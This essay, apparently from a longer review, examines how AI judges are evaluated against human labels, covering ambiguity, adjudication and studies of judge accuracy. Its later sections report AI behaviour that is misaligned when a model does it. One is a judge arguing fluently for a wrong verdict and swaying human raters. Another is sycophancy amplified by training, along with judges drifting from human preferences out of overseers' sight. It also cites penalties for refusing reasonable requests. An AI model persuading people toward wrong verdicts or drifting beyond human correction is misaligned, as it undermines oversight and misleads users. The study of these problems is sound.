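lowest share = clear positives / all texts

highest share = (clear positives + ambiguous texts) / all texts

Suppose 100 texts include 60 clear positives, 25 clear negatives and 15 ambiguous ones. The positive share then lies between 60% and 75%. A majority vote on the ambiguous texts might give 68%, and readers could not tell that eight of those percentage points depended on how people happened to read them.

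The width of the range equals the share of ambiguous texts, which a researcher can't count by hand in a large collection. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that share from disagreement among models, then correct the estimate using a random sample that a person has reviewed. Suppose the models' disagreement marks 12% of 10,000 texts as ambiguous. In a random sample of 500, it also marks 12%, but the reviewer finds that 15% allow more than one label, so the corrected range is 15 points wide. Anchor labels correct for a lenient judge in the same way, except that here the reviewer decides whether a text has one correct label, not which label that is.

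The method assumes that the labels on clear texts are correct, although an extension relaxes this. It is also uninformative when many texts are ambiguous. If 60 of the 100 were ambiguous, the range would be 60 points wide, and the researcher would do better to rewrite the codebook.

### Scoring against the distribution of labels

A range suits a researcher who wants one percentage for a whole collection. To score a judge item by item, a researcher can use the distribution of human labels as the reference, which preserves a 70 to 30 split among people on an item.

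Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, show how much disagreement a majority label can hide. They compared each annotator with the majority on eight labelling tasks. When labelling whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. On the sentiment task, about a third of the 1,481 annotators also had very low agreement with the majority. The majority included each annotator's own vote, which would have raised the kappas. Some of those annotators were probably careless, but agreement on the sentiment task also differed by race. The average kappa with the majority was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a small but statistically significant gap. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. Group-wise replacement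 tests check an AI judge for such gaps, which matter most when majority labels are used to train a model, because the model may then lose minority views.

A common way to compare two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over labels of human share × ln(human share / judge's share)

The divergence is 0 when the judge's distribution matches the human one and grows as the two differ more. Researchers can get the judge's distribution by running it several times on the same item. Suppose 70% of people call a comment toxic. A judge that does so in 60% of its runs has a divergence of 0.02, and one that does so in 95% has a divergence of 0.32. The second judge would look better against the majority label because it labels the comment toxic more often. The super-consistent judges would also do badly on this measure if their high agreement comes from always giving the most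 common answer.

Estimating a distribution takes many raters. With ten per item, the observed share for this comment would typically be off by about 14 percentage points. The method also counts a careless click as an opinion, so someone still has to check the raters' work.

### When one rater would accept two labels

Even a perfectly measured distribution of labels may not show whether raters disagree with each other or each find more than one label reasonable. Suppose 100 raters split evenly over whether a comment is toxic. The same votes could come from 50 raters who are sure that it is and 50 who are sure that it isn't, or from 100 raters who all think either answer is reasonable and choose at random because the form allows only one.

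Guerdan and colleagues use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where more than one rating is defensible. This can happen because an item lacks context or because the property being rated, such as toxicity, has no complete definition. They prove that when raters must choose one label, with no instructions for what to do if several seem right, infinitely many patterns of underlying opinion fit the same votes.

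They propose asking each rater for a response set, which contains every label the rater considers reasonable. The researcher then calculates how often each label appears in these sets. If the 100 raters are sure of their answers, "toxic" and "not toxic" each appear in 50% of the sets, and if they all accept both labels, each appears in 100%. The judge also gives response sets, and its score is the average squared difference between its percentages and the human ones.

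The difference matters if, for example, a moderator wants to remove any comment that at least 60% of raters could reasonably call toxic. That rule removes a comment if every rater accepts both labels but keeps it if half the raters firmly reject "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues think the person using the judge should decide what happens to comments that could reasonably get either label. A forced choice leaves that decision to the raters, and humans and models may decide differently.

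Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, running each model ten times per item. The models differed widely in how they handled a forced choice. When rating the fluency of news summaries, a model that answered "not fluent" would also have accepted "fluent" 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model.

They then asked what happens when a developer picks the judge with the best forced-choice score. On toxicity, that judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with human decisions than those of Mistral Small, which the usual method had ranked seventh of eight. On fluency, one standard measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points of error to the estimated share of fluent summaries.

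These results depend on human response sets that Guerdan and colleagues simulated, because the datasets contained only forced choices. They varied how often a person who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, within the range they had found for the models, and kept that rate constant across items in a task. The 30% is therefore close to a worst case, and it applies if people hedge as the simulation assumes. When the simulated rate was below 20% to 30%, choosing judges by KL divergence from the human votes worked almost as well as choosing them with response sets.

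The remedy takes little enough work that developers needn't wait for better evidence. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items was nearly as good as having response sets for every item. Developers can also add a "maybe" or "tie" option and tell raters exactly when to use it.

### Why physicians disagree

If ambiguity causes much of the disagreement, experts should disagree too. Borgohain and Mariathas examined HealthBench, a test of chatbots' answers to health questions. Physicians decided whether a reply met a criterion in each of its 29,511 cases, and they disagreed in 22.5% of them. HealthBench's developers found that GPT-4.1, used as a judge, agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other.

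Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variance in the physicians' labels and differences between criteria explained 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained. The low figure for physicians rules out the simple explanation that some are strict and others lenient.

The 81.8% doesn't measure ambiguity, or even disagreement, because some replies meet a criterion and others don't, so the labels would vary from case to case even if the physicians always agreed. Two physicians disagree about 22% of the time, which accounts for 0.11 of the unexplained variance of 0.148. The remainder, roughly a quarter, must come from differences between cases. The disagreement itself includes chance inconsistency. No physician graded the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reviewed borderline breast biopsies a second time repeated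 their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

In a separate, more informative group of labels, physicians had marked some of the health questions as uncertain, either because the question was unclear or lacked information, or because medicine has no settled answer.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
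| Missing information or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, as Aroyo and Welty's account would predict. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. This may be because a reply can clearly meet a criterion, such as admitting that the evidence is mixed, even when the medical question is open. These categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it could still come from ambiguity, error or both.

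### Reliability weights on preference data

Preference labels allow a different test. If each comparison has a correct answer that some labels report badly, giving less weight to the unreliable labels should improve predictions. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out one version of the idea, in which each comparison has a weight *w* from 0 to 1:

probability of the reported label = *w* × *p* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *p*)

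Here *p* is the model's probability that the true preference matches the report. If *p* is 80%, a weight of 0.9 gives 74%. A genuine tie gets a weight of 0.5, which gives 50% whatever the value of *p*, so the comparison has no effect on training. An even split between raters therefore adds nothing to training, although Plank's side of the debate would regard the split as the finding.

In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) tested more than ten signals of a comparison's reliability on six preference datasets, including MT-Bench and votes from Chatbot Arena. The signals included the rater's command of English, fatigue and the number of reviews. Li reports that weighting comparisons by these signals made no difference. On the four datasets with published figures, weighting changed the prediction penalty by at most 0.0002, compared with a penalty of 0.69 for always answering 50%. For the other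 two, the original Arena data and UltraFeedback, Li gives no figures and says only that weighting hurt.

We would expect this if the disputed comparisons had no correct answer, but equally if they had one and the signals were poor guides to it. For example, a rater with excellent English may still miss a factual error.

Li's null result also covers only signals about individual comparisons. Li found that information about each judge's reliability did improve predictions. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) also reports that annotators differ, with estimated reliabilities from 0.48 to 0.70 in the HelpSteer2 dataset. Without known answers, though, a low score could mean either carelessness or unusual taste. At least one signal about individual comparisons is informative too. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports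 on comparisons in HelpSteer3, a related dataset, where all annotators but one preferred the same reply. The stronger their preference, the more likely the remaining annotator was to share it. So some comparisons have much more stable answers than others, and Li's null result doesn't show that preferences in general lack a right label.

### Can ambiguity excuse an error?

This position is open to abuse because a developer can defend any mistake by calling the item ambiguous. Suppose a judge disagrees with the human label on 18 of 100 items and so scores 82%. If the developer excludes 15 items as ambiguous, including 12 of those 18, the judge disagrees on only 6 of the remaining 85 and its score rises to 93%.

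Nakamura and colleagues advise researchers to treat a text as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out a second defensible label. This is cautious when estimating a share, because it widens the range, but it is generous when scoring a judge, because the judge can't be wrong on an ambiguous item. A developer should therefore decide which items are ambiguous before seeing the judge's labels, and report the score both with and without them.

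Defenders of the position reply that clearer instructions can separate ambiguity from error. If raters disagree because a codebook doesn't cover a case, adding a rule for it should bring them into agreement, as the revised codebook did for Nakamura and colleagues' coders. Röttger and colleagues' experiment with hate speech guidelines also supports this. A rater who still gives the wrong label after the rule is made explicit has made a mistake.

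The reply works best for tasks with a codebook, but even there raters can agree on the wrong thing. A rule that counts a text as "about security" whenever it contains the word "security" would produce almost perfect agreement and miss what most researchers mean by the concept. Clear instructions also don't help much when an item is difficult. People who know what counts as a valid proof can still disagree about a long one because some of them have overlooked a flaw. If disagreement survives a clear rule, a researcher can ask for response sets, in which raters mark every label they think could be correct. A rater who overlooked the flaw will mark only "valid", while one who finds the item ambiguous will mark both labels. For pure preferences, such as which of two blog posts about Hawaii people like better, no instruction can supply the answer, and an even split may be the correct result.

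## Who is right when humans and judges disagree

If an item has a correct label and the instructions are clear, a human and an AI judge can't both be right when they label it differently. Agreement figures don't show which label is wrong. To find out, a researcher needs a check independent of both, such as a public record, an answer key or an expert who examines the evidence afresh.

### Adjudicating the disagreements

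The human rater and the AI judge first label the same items separately. The researcher then gives the items on which they differ to an adjudicator, who decides which label is correct. The adjudicator should see the two labels in random order, with no sign of which came from the judge. The researcher should also withhold the judge's reasons, because they can be persuasive and the human rater usually hasn't given any.

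With two possible labels, exactly one side is right in each disagreement. The items on which they agree affect both accuracies equally, so:

judge's accuracy − human's accuracy = (judge's wins − judge's losses) / number of items

Suppose they differ on 26 of 100 items and the judge is right on 18 of those. It has 18 wins and 8 losses, so it is 10 percentage points more accurate than the human. (With three or more labels both can be wrong, and such an item counts for neither side.)

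Twenty-six disagreements are too few to be sure of this. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time. Random mistakes by the adjudicator would tend to narrow the measured gap.

An adjudicator whose mistakes favour one side is a bigger problem, and a second AI model's mistakes are likely to favour the AI judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined the errors of one judging model on HealthBench, the test of chatbots' health answers. Three other AI judges repeated those errors in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if they had erred independently. An error here presumably means a departure from the physicians' labels, so some of the repeated errors may be correct answers that the physicians missed, but even then another model would tend to side with the first.

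Like discrepant analysis, this design misses errors that the human and the judge share, because the adjudicator sees only the items on which they disagree. If the human and the judge are right on all 74 items where they agree, their accuracies are 82% and 92%. If they share a mistake on 20 of those items, their accuracies are 62% and 72%, but the adjudicator's verdicts are the same. Having the adjudicator also review a random sample of the agreed items would expose such mistakes and show whether the adjudicator finds fault with everything.

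None of the following studies uses this design in full, but each has some check beyond the labels it compares.

### Answers on public record

No adjudicator is needed if the right answer is on record. Törnberg could look up the answers when he asked people and GPT-4 to infer politicians' parties from single Twitter messages. The American part of his test had 500 messages, half from each party. Three researchers with doctorates in political science or related fields labelled all of them, and ten crowd workers labelled each message.

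| Labeller | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.4% |
| Majority of the three experts | 86.0% |
| Most common answer of ten crowd workers | 85.4% |
| Average expert | 83.0% |
| Average crowd worker | 80.4% |

GPT-4 classified 37 more messages correctly than the expert majority did, a lead of 7.4 percentage points. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 37 messages. If Törnberg had used the expert majority as his reference standard, GPT-4 could have scored at most 92.6%.

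One message praised Down Syndrome Awareness Month. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers attributed it to a Democrat, probably because they associate Democrats with support for minorities. GPT-4 correctly chose Republican and suggested a link with opposition to abortion. Most people made the same mistake, so only the public record shows that GPT-4 was right.

People labelled only the American messages. In the other ten countries, Törnberg compared GPT-4 with two trained classifiers. Some messages, such as birthday wishes to staff, contained almost no clue to the author's party. GPT-4 might also have memorized who wrote some of the messages, but Törnberg checked this with a sample of ordinary users whose affiliation was not public and reports similar performance. The study dates from the first months of GPT-4 and remains one of the clearest cases of a model outperforming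 experts when the correct answer did not depend on human judgement.

### Answers that experts agreed on

Most labels can't be checked against a public record. Bermejo, Gago and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, therefore constructed their own answers for 210 Spanish news articles about a programme to pay municipalities' overdue bills. The easier tasks were to list and count the municipalities in each article. The harder ones were to decide whether the article criticised the municipal government, who made the criticism and whom it targeted.

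One author completed all five tasks for every article. A second author or a research assistant then did the same, and where the two differed, they discussed it with other authors until they agreed. The second reader matched the first on 82% to 91% of the articles, depending on the task.

The study compared the models with 146 students at a Spanish university, who typically labelled three articles each for course credit. All four models scored higher than the students on every task, although the lead of the weakest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was not statistically significant in identifying who made the criticism. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also outperformed the better half of the students. The stronger models generally did better on articles the authors had disagreed about than the students did on the easier ones.

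The authors' answers are weaker evidence than a public record because the authors chose the tasks, and the second reader received the first reader's answers along with the article, which may have discouraged disagreement. But the answer key didn't come from the students, so a model gained nothing by copying their mistakes. The study supports replacing students with a model on this kind of task, but it doesn't show that a model is better than the experts, because even the best models matched the final answers somewhat less often than the second reader matched the first.

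Bermejo and colleagues also found the models far more consistent than the students. Two runs of the same model agreed on whether an article criticised the municipal government at least 97% of the time, while two students agreed 58% of the time. The comparison is uneven because it measures a model's agreement with itself but agreement between different students, so it doesn't show how often a student would give a different answer on a second reading.

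### Questions the judge can't answer

Both studies asked models to interpret texts they could read well. Grading a solution to a hard problem is different, because the judge may not know the right answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,200 model responses to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Experts wrote or corrected a reference answer for every question. Three analysts with finance degrees then marked each response correct or incorrect, and the researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear consensus.

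The AI judges also answered the questions themselves. The table shows how well four judges agreed with the analysts when the judge's own answer was right and when it was wrong. The scores must already be corrected for chance, because the lowest is far below the raw agreement that guessing between two labels would produce.

| Judge | Own answer right, no reference | Own answer right, human-written reference | Own answer wrong, no reference | Own answer wrong and used as reference | Own answer wrong, human-written reference |
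|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

The judges did much worse on questions they had answered incorrectly, except for Yi, which also did poorly on those it had answered correctly. Skewed labels could explain part of the drop. Most other models probably also get the questions GPT-4o misses wrong, so most of the responses would be incorrect, and chance-corrected scores fall when one label dominates. But GPT-4o reached 0.67 on the same group of questions when it had a human-written reference, so skewed labels can't explain most of the drop.

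A judge with a good average score can therefore be nearly useless on the hardest questions, which matter most when developers test a new model. Newer judges can answer more of these questions, but developers will also want to use these judges on harder questions.

The study is weaker evidence that people are better judges, because the analysts always had the reference answer and could look things up, while the judges without a reference had neither advantage. Adding the reference raised GPT-4o's overall score from 0.48 to 0.68 and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.78. Krumdick and colleagues also found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, agreed better with the analysts when it had human-written references than GPT-4o did with its own. Having a correct answer helped the judges, and people had supplied the correct answers to these questions.

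Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that MT-Bench supplied for mathematics and reasoning questions, all written by GPT-4, and found that 15 were incorrect or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3. Zheng and colleagues let their human raters see reference solutions for some of these questions too. If these were the same solutions, a wrong one could have misled both GPT-4 and the humans, and their agreement would have hidden the error.

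In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge with neither a reference answer nor background knowledge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.645 on 500 pairs. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each of the two labels, so guessing gives 0.5. Giving the judge background knowledge raised its score to 0.852, and giving it a reference answer instead raised it to 0.919. Part of the reference's advantage was that a correct response repeats the reference, which makes it easy to recognise.

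A judge also has to follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that AI judges often fail to do so when the reference contradicts what they learned in training. The researchers created these conflicts by swapping in different reference answers, so a judge that ignored a swapped answer disobeyed its instructions but may well have been factually right. The result gives reason to worry that a judge would also reject a true reference, though it doesn't establish how often that would happen.

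### Medical errors that the first readers missed

Unlike Krumdick and colleagues' analysts, the human readers in *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) had no answer key. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers went section by section through chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, looking for factual errors. All the readers of a section gave it the same label in 1,339 of the 1,741 sections that made factual claims, and they reported an error in only six of those 1,339.

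GPT-5 searched the same text. Cecil and Freedman then sent 834 sections to adjudicators, mostly because the readers had disagreed or because GPT-5 had flagged something they had passed. A medical expert and a fact-checker each ruled on these sections. In 70% of the pairings between a first reader's label and an expert's, the expert saw an error that the reader had missed. In under 3%, the reader marked an error that the expert did not.

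GPT-5's results depended heavily on the choice of reference. Only 2% of its flags counted as correct against the readers' unanimous labels, so a developer would have discarded it as a source of false alarms. When the experts' rulings were added to the reference, 90% counted as correct. GPT-5 found 71% of the errors in that enlarged reference, while an individual reader found 21%.

GPT-5 matched the expert on 599 of the 834 sections, while an average reader matched on about 227. GPT-5 and the readers gave the same label on the rest of the 1,741 sections, so the difference of 372 makes GPT-5 about 21 percentage points more accurate overall. Using the fact-checkers' rulings instead gives almost the same result.

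But the experts reported errors in most sections, including 90% of those that GPT-5 had flagged and 71% of the disputed sections that it had not. A judge that flagged all 834 sections would have agreed with the experts 84% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5. Much of GPT-5's lead therefore comes from flagging far more often than the readers did. When two experts ruled on the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but they reported errors so often that chance alone would produce about 80% agreement. Having the experts check a random sample of sections that everyone had passed would have shown how often they report errors in ordinary text.

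The adjudication wasn't blind either. The expert adjudicators read the comments from GPT-5 and the first readers before settling on a final label, and some reported errors they had missed at first. This can't explain the whole result, because they had already marked a major error in 35% of the judgments they made before reading the comments. Some of the remaining gap comes from different definitions of an error. Under the guidelines, the first readers didn't have to verify citations, but the adjudicators often counted false citations and missing information as errors.

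The study is strong evidence that a single reading misses many errors in long medical answers, but weaker evidence of GPT-5's exact accuracy. GPT-5 also missed errors that people caught, so Cecil and Freedman recommend using it alongside human readers. Adjudication also covered 35 sections because the researchers had tried to plant an error in each and neither GPT-5 nor any reader had reported one. Adjudicating only the disagreements would have skipped these sections.

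Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern in MedExpert, an existing dataset of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young people's mental health. Medical experts reviewed the sections that GPT-5 flagged but the original annotators had passed, and judged that 78% contained an error. Some errors were trivial or outside what MedExpert was designed to measure, but others, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, could have harmed a patient.

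### Did GPT-4 correct the MT-Bench raters or persuade them?

Zheng and colleagues asked the MT-Bench raters themselves to reconsider, rather than using an adjudicator. When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the website displayed GPT-4's reasoning under the notice "Here is a judgment that disagrees with your choice. Is it reasonable?" The rater could call GPT-4's judgment reasonable and keep their vote, call it reasonable and change their vote, or call it wrong.

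Raters called GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. So in 41% of cases they found its judgment reasonable but preferred their own, and in 25% they rejected it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's judgments may help people judge better.

Raters who switched to GPT-4's verdict were probably right to do so in some cases. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asked for bio-energy headlines that handled the ethical problems carefully, and GPT-4 pointed out that one response ignored the ethics. A rater who had overlooked that part of the request had good reason to switch.

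But GPT-4 could produce an equally fluent argument for a wrong verdict. In one case, it compared two responses to a question about how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. One response correctly gave 19, the number of integers from −14 to 4. The other worked through the inequality step by step but miscounted the integers as 20. GPT-4 repeated the miscount in its own working and judged the wrong response correct, although it found 19 when given the question separately. A rater who had voted for the correct response would have seen GPT-4's confident derivation of 20.

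We can't tell from the 34% figure whether GPT-4 corrected the raters' mistakes or just persuaded them. Suppose GPT-4 was right in half of the disagreements. If raters changed their votes 60% of the time when it was right and 8% of the time when it was wrong, the overall rate would be 34%, and most of the changes would be corrections. If they changed their votes 34% of the time whether or not it was right, the overall rate would be the same, but they would be no more accurate than before.

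To separate the two, a researcher would need to compare how often raters switch when the judge is right and when it is wrong, using disagreements with known answers. A fair test would also show some raters an equally fluent argument for their original vote, whereas the MT-Bench raters saw only an argument against it. Those raters also did not reconsider the votes on which they and GPT-4 agreed, so any mistakes they shared were left uncorrected.

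The 41% is easier to interpret because in those cases the raters accepted that a different verdict was reasonable. This fits the view that many comparisons have more than one defensible label. The follow-up therefore supports the claim that a disagreement need not be an error more strongly than the claim that GPT-4 was usually right.

### Facts, expert judgment and taste

On checkable facts, the evidence doesn't consistently favour humans or AI judges. GPT-4 inferred politicians' parties more accurately than experts did, and GPT-5 reported many medical errors that human readers had missed. But a judge's verdicts were poor on problems it couldn't solve, and improved when it was given the answer. When an answer key exists, researchers should score both humans and judges against it, as the CIFAR-10H check did with photographs. Without one, they can use adjudicated disagreements and a sample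 of agreements as anchor labels.

Disagreements over expert judgment are harder to settle because the adjudicators may disagree too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes an essay from a Thai bar exam that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5 or 6. The examiner who gave it 1 objected that the candidate had omitted the decisive section of the law. All three models identified the same omission but rated the reasoning acceptable. The dispute was over how many marks to deduct for the omission, and rereading the essay couldn't settle that. One essay can't show how often this happens, but it shows why a score close to the examiners' average isn't necessarily correct.

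*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) tested the problem on professionals by grading one financial analyst's model of a company against another's. It used 137 models of 65 companies and compared quantities such as revenue forecasts and discount rates. Such grading counts any difference from the reference analyst as an error, even if both estimates are defensible. Disagreeing with a single expert on such a question therefore doesn't show that a judge is wrong.

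A detailed rubric can narrow the range of defensible answers. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of long financial tasks, human graders using a rubric had a correlation of 0.965 with the lead expert's scores. An AI judge's correlation with expert grades was 0.627 with the rubric and 0.204 without it. The human graders were therefore much better substitutes for the expert. Their agreement shows that they applied the rubric as the expert did, but not that the rubric rewards the right things. For this kind of work, several experts should judge each dispute independently, and researchers should report how often the experts disagree.

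When the question is purely one of taste, an adjudicator who rules that one of two Hawaii blog posts is better only adds another vote. Giving the judge a single correct answer can even mislead it when many outputs are acceptable. When *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* gave a judge one reference summary of a text, the judge tended to flag more correct sentences in other summaries as wrong, though the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. If the target is what a group prefers, the researcher should ask more members of the group and check whether the judge predicts their votes. The judge is then wrong if it mispredicts how the group's votes split, and a disagreement with one rater is not evidence of that.

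## What alignment loses if human preference stops setting the target

When an AI judge predicts how a group of people will vote, their votes still decide whether the judge is right. The judge takes over the measuring, but people's preferences remain the target. People debating AI judges often confuse this change with a larger one, in which human preferences stop being the target.

### Instrument and target

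The table gives an example of each combination for a chatbot's replies.

| | Target: what users prefer | Target: whether the reply is true |
|---|---|---|
| People do the labelling | Users vote for the reply they like better | Experts check every claim |
| An AI judge does the labelling | The judge predicts the users' votes | The judge compares every claim with a source |

A developer can replace human labelers with AI judges, stop using human preference as the target, or do both. Most of the practical arguments for AI judges, such as their low cost and consistency, support only the first change.

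But changing the instrument can also change the target without anyone deciding to. Suppose a developer trains a judge on users' votes, and it matches the users' usual preference on 95% of comparisons and is wrong on the other 5%. Because new votes cost money, the developer uses this judge's labels to train both the next assistant and the next judge. The second judge matches the first on 95% of comparisons. If its disagreements with the first judge are unrelated to the first judge's mistakes, it matches the users on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%, where the second term covers the mistakes it happens to reverse. The table continues the calculation.

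| Judge | Match with the previous judge | Match with users |
|---|---|---|
| First | | 95.0% |
| Second | 95% | 90.5% |
| Third | 95% | 86.5% |
| Fifth | 95% | 79.5% |
| Tenth | 95% | 67.4% |

A developer who checks each judge only against the previous one sees 95% agreement every time. Yet by the fifth judge, the assistant is learning preferences that differ from the users' on one comparison in five. A user's objection no longer counts as evidence that the judge is wrong, because the judge's labels have become the reference standard. The calculation shows that drift can stay hidden, but it doesn't show that drift happens at this rate. A few hundred fresh comparisons labelled by users would reveal the drift.

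### An outside signal

Such drift matters in practice only if AI judges and people reward different things. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) measured this for AI-written answers to scientific questions by having four open-weight models judge pairs of answers that people had already compared. The pairs came from SciArena, which has 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA, which has only 169 comparisons.

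A regression estimated how each feature of an answer affected its chance of winning, with the other measured features held constant. The table shows how many percentage points that chance changes when an answer's lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation.

| Dataset and feature | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| SciArena: variety of sources | +1.8 | +5.2 to +7.5 |
| SciArena: number of citations | −3.5 | Llama −2.1, Skywork −12.8, others not significant |
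| SciArena: length | −1.2, not significant | Gemma and Qwen strongly favour longer answers |
| ResearchQA: variety of sources | +11.7 | Llama +7.8, Gemma +8.8, others not significant |
| ResearchQA: mismatched citations | −10.1 | No comparable penalty |
| ResearchQA: length | +21.4 | Llama +9.1, Gemma +11.2, Qwen +5.9, no bias in Skywork |

A citation is mismatched if its number has no entry in the reference list, or if a listed entry is never cited in the text. This fault is visible in the answer itself, so finding it doesn't require opening the sources, which only the people could do. Training an assistant on these judges' labels might therefore do less to keep its references in order than training it on the people's labels.

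But these are correlations, and the people may have rejected answers with mismatched citations because of other faults they found in the sources. Hou and colleagues also experimentally altered one answer's reference list while leaving its text unchanged, and the judges did react. Wrong years or scrambled titles lowered the judges' preference for the altered answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the references' web addresses, so that links led to the wrong papers, lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points. The judges also penalised false past years more than future years, even though a paper can't have a future publication date. They clearly respond to citations, but perhaps not to whether the citations are valid.

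Finding these differences required human votes on the same pairs. A developer can use the votes to decide what to investigate, but they don't show who is right, since people may dislike numerous citations for a good reason or because they are tiring to read. Hou and colleagues warn that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such differences.

When the target is a fact, signals other than human preference can reveal that an AI judge has drifted. Developers now also train models with automatic checks, which *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes as testing whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. A judge that drifted away from correct answers would fail these checks even if nobody collected another preference label. For matters of taste, only people's own choices can reveal the drift. A second AI judge is a poor substitute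 because models often share errors.

### Authority over systems that act for people

People who rely on an AI system may want a say in how it behaves, and even a judge that predicted every user's vote perfectly would not give them one. Similarly, a perfect opinion poll would not entitle a government to cancel an election, because voters use elections to decide who governs them as well as to report what they think.

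Preference labels provide less of this authority than the comparison suggests. Most users never label anything for training, and the developer chooses the raters and writes their instructions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, ask whose judgments should determine the standards for AI systems, and object to treating raters' judgments as if they were overall preferences. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains their view, raters comparing two replies judge which is the better example of its kind, and this may differ from what they or the eventual users want. For example, a rater who dislikes formal prose can still choose the formal version of a business letter because they are applying a standard, often one that somebody else chose.

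Labels also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes them as a static snapshot, because the training signal stays fixed while users and the world change. An AI judge trained on old labels can keep applying them to new outputs for years at little cost. If people came to dislike chatbots that imitate friendship, the judge would still reward the imitation.

Human labelling therefore gives people only weak authority, which they would lose if it ended. People have more control if they can reject an update, contest a decision or change the AI judge's rules. A developer could offer all three while using an AI judge for routine labelling, as long as people's objections could change the standard.

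### How a consistent judge hides disagreement

Suppose 60% of people prefer a warm reply and 40% prefer a blunt one. Under the formula that links scores to preferences, a reward model trained on their votes scores the warm reply 0.41 points higher. A consistent AI judge always picks the warm reply. If a reward model trained on the judge's labels assigns that choice a 99% probability, the gap grows to 4.6 points.

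Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard description of how training on such scores changes an assistant. For two replies it gives:

new odds of the warm reply = old odds × e^(pressure × score lead)

Pressure is the strength with which training favours high scores over staying close to the original model. If the original model gave each reply half the time, the trained assistant gives the warm reply this often:

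| Source of the labels | Pressure of 1 | Pressure of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The people's votes | 60% | 88% |
| The consistent judge | 99% | Almost 100% |

At a pressure of 1, training on human votes preserves the split, while training on the judge's labels almost eliminates the blunt reply. At a pressure of 5, the assistant trained on human votes also neglects the minority. The judge's labels make the loss worse, but strong training on a single score causes much of it even with human votes.

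People disagree in ways that such training could hide. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset of preferences from a diverse group of people, and found that they defined even widely shared values, such as truthfulness, in conflicting ways. They also disagreed about how human-like a model should be and how strict its safety rules should be. The study concludes that ordinary training on human feedback lets the majority's preferences absorb those of minorities.

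An AI judge could preserve more of this variety than a single majority label does if a developer asked it to predict how people's votes would split or what different groups would choose. The variety is lost mainly because each item must have one answer. But someone must still ask the groups to check the judge's predictions, which can be as wrong as a predicted majority label.

### What human labels reward

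These losses matter less if the labels measured the wrong thing. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this with crowd workers. One group marked ten kinds of error in models' outputs, such as factual mistakes and repetition, and another group rated the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less, so an output could easily contain them and still score well.

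In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that made the models write either cautiously or assertively, and checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The crowd workers missed factual errors more often when the answer sounded assertive. The workers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality ratings, although the correlation alone can't show which caused the other.

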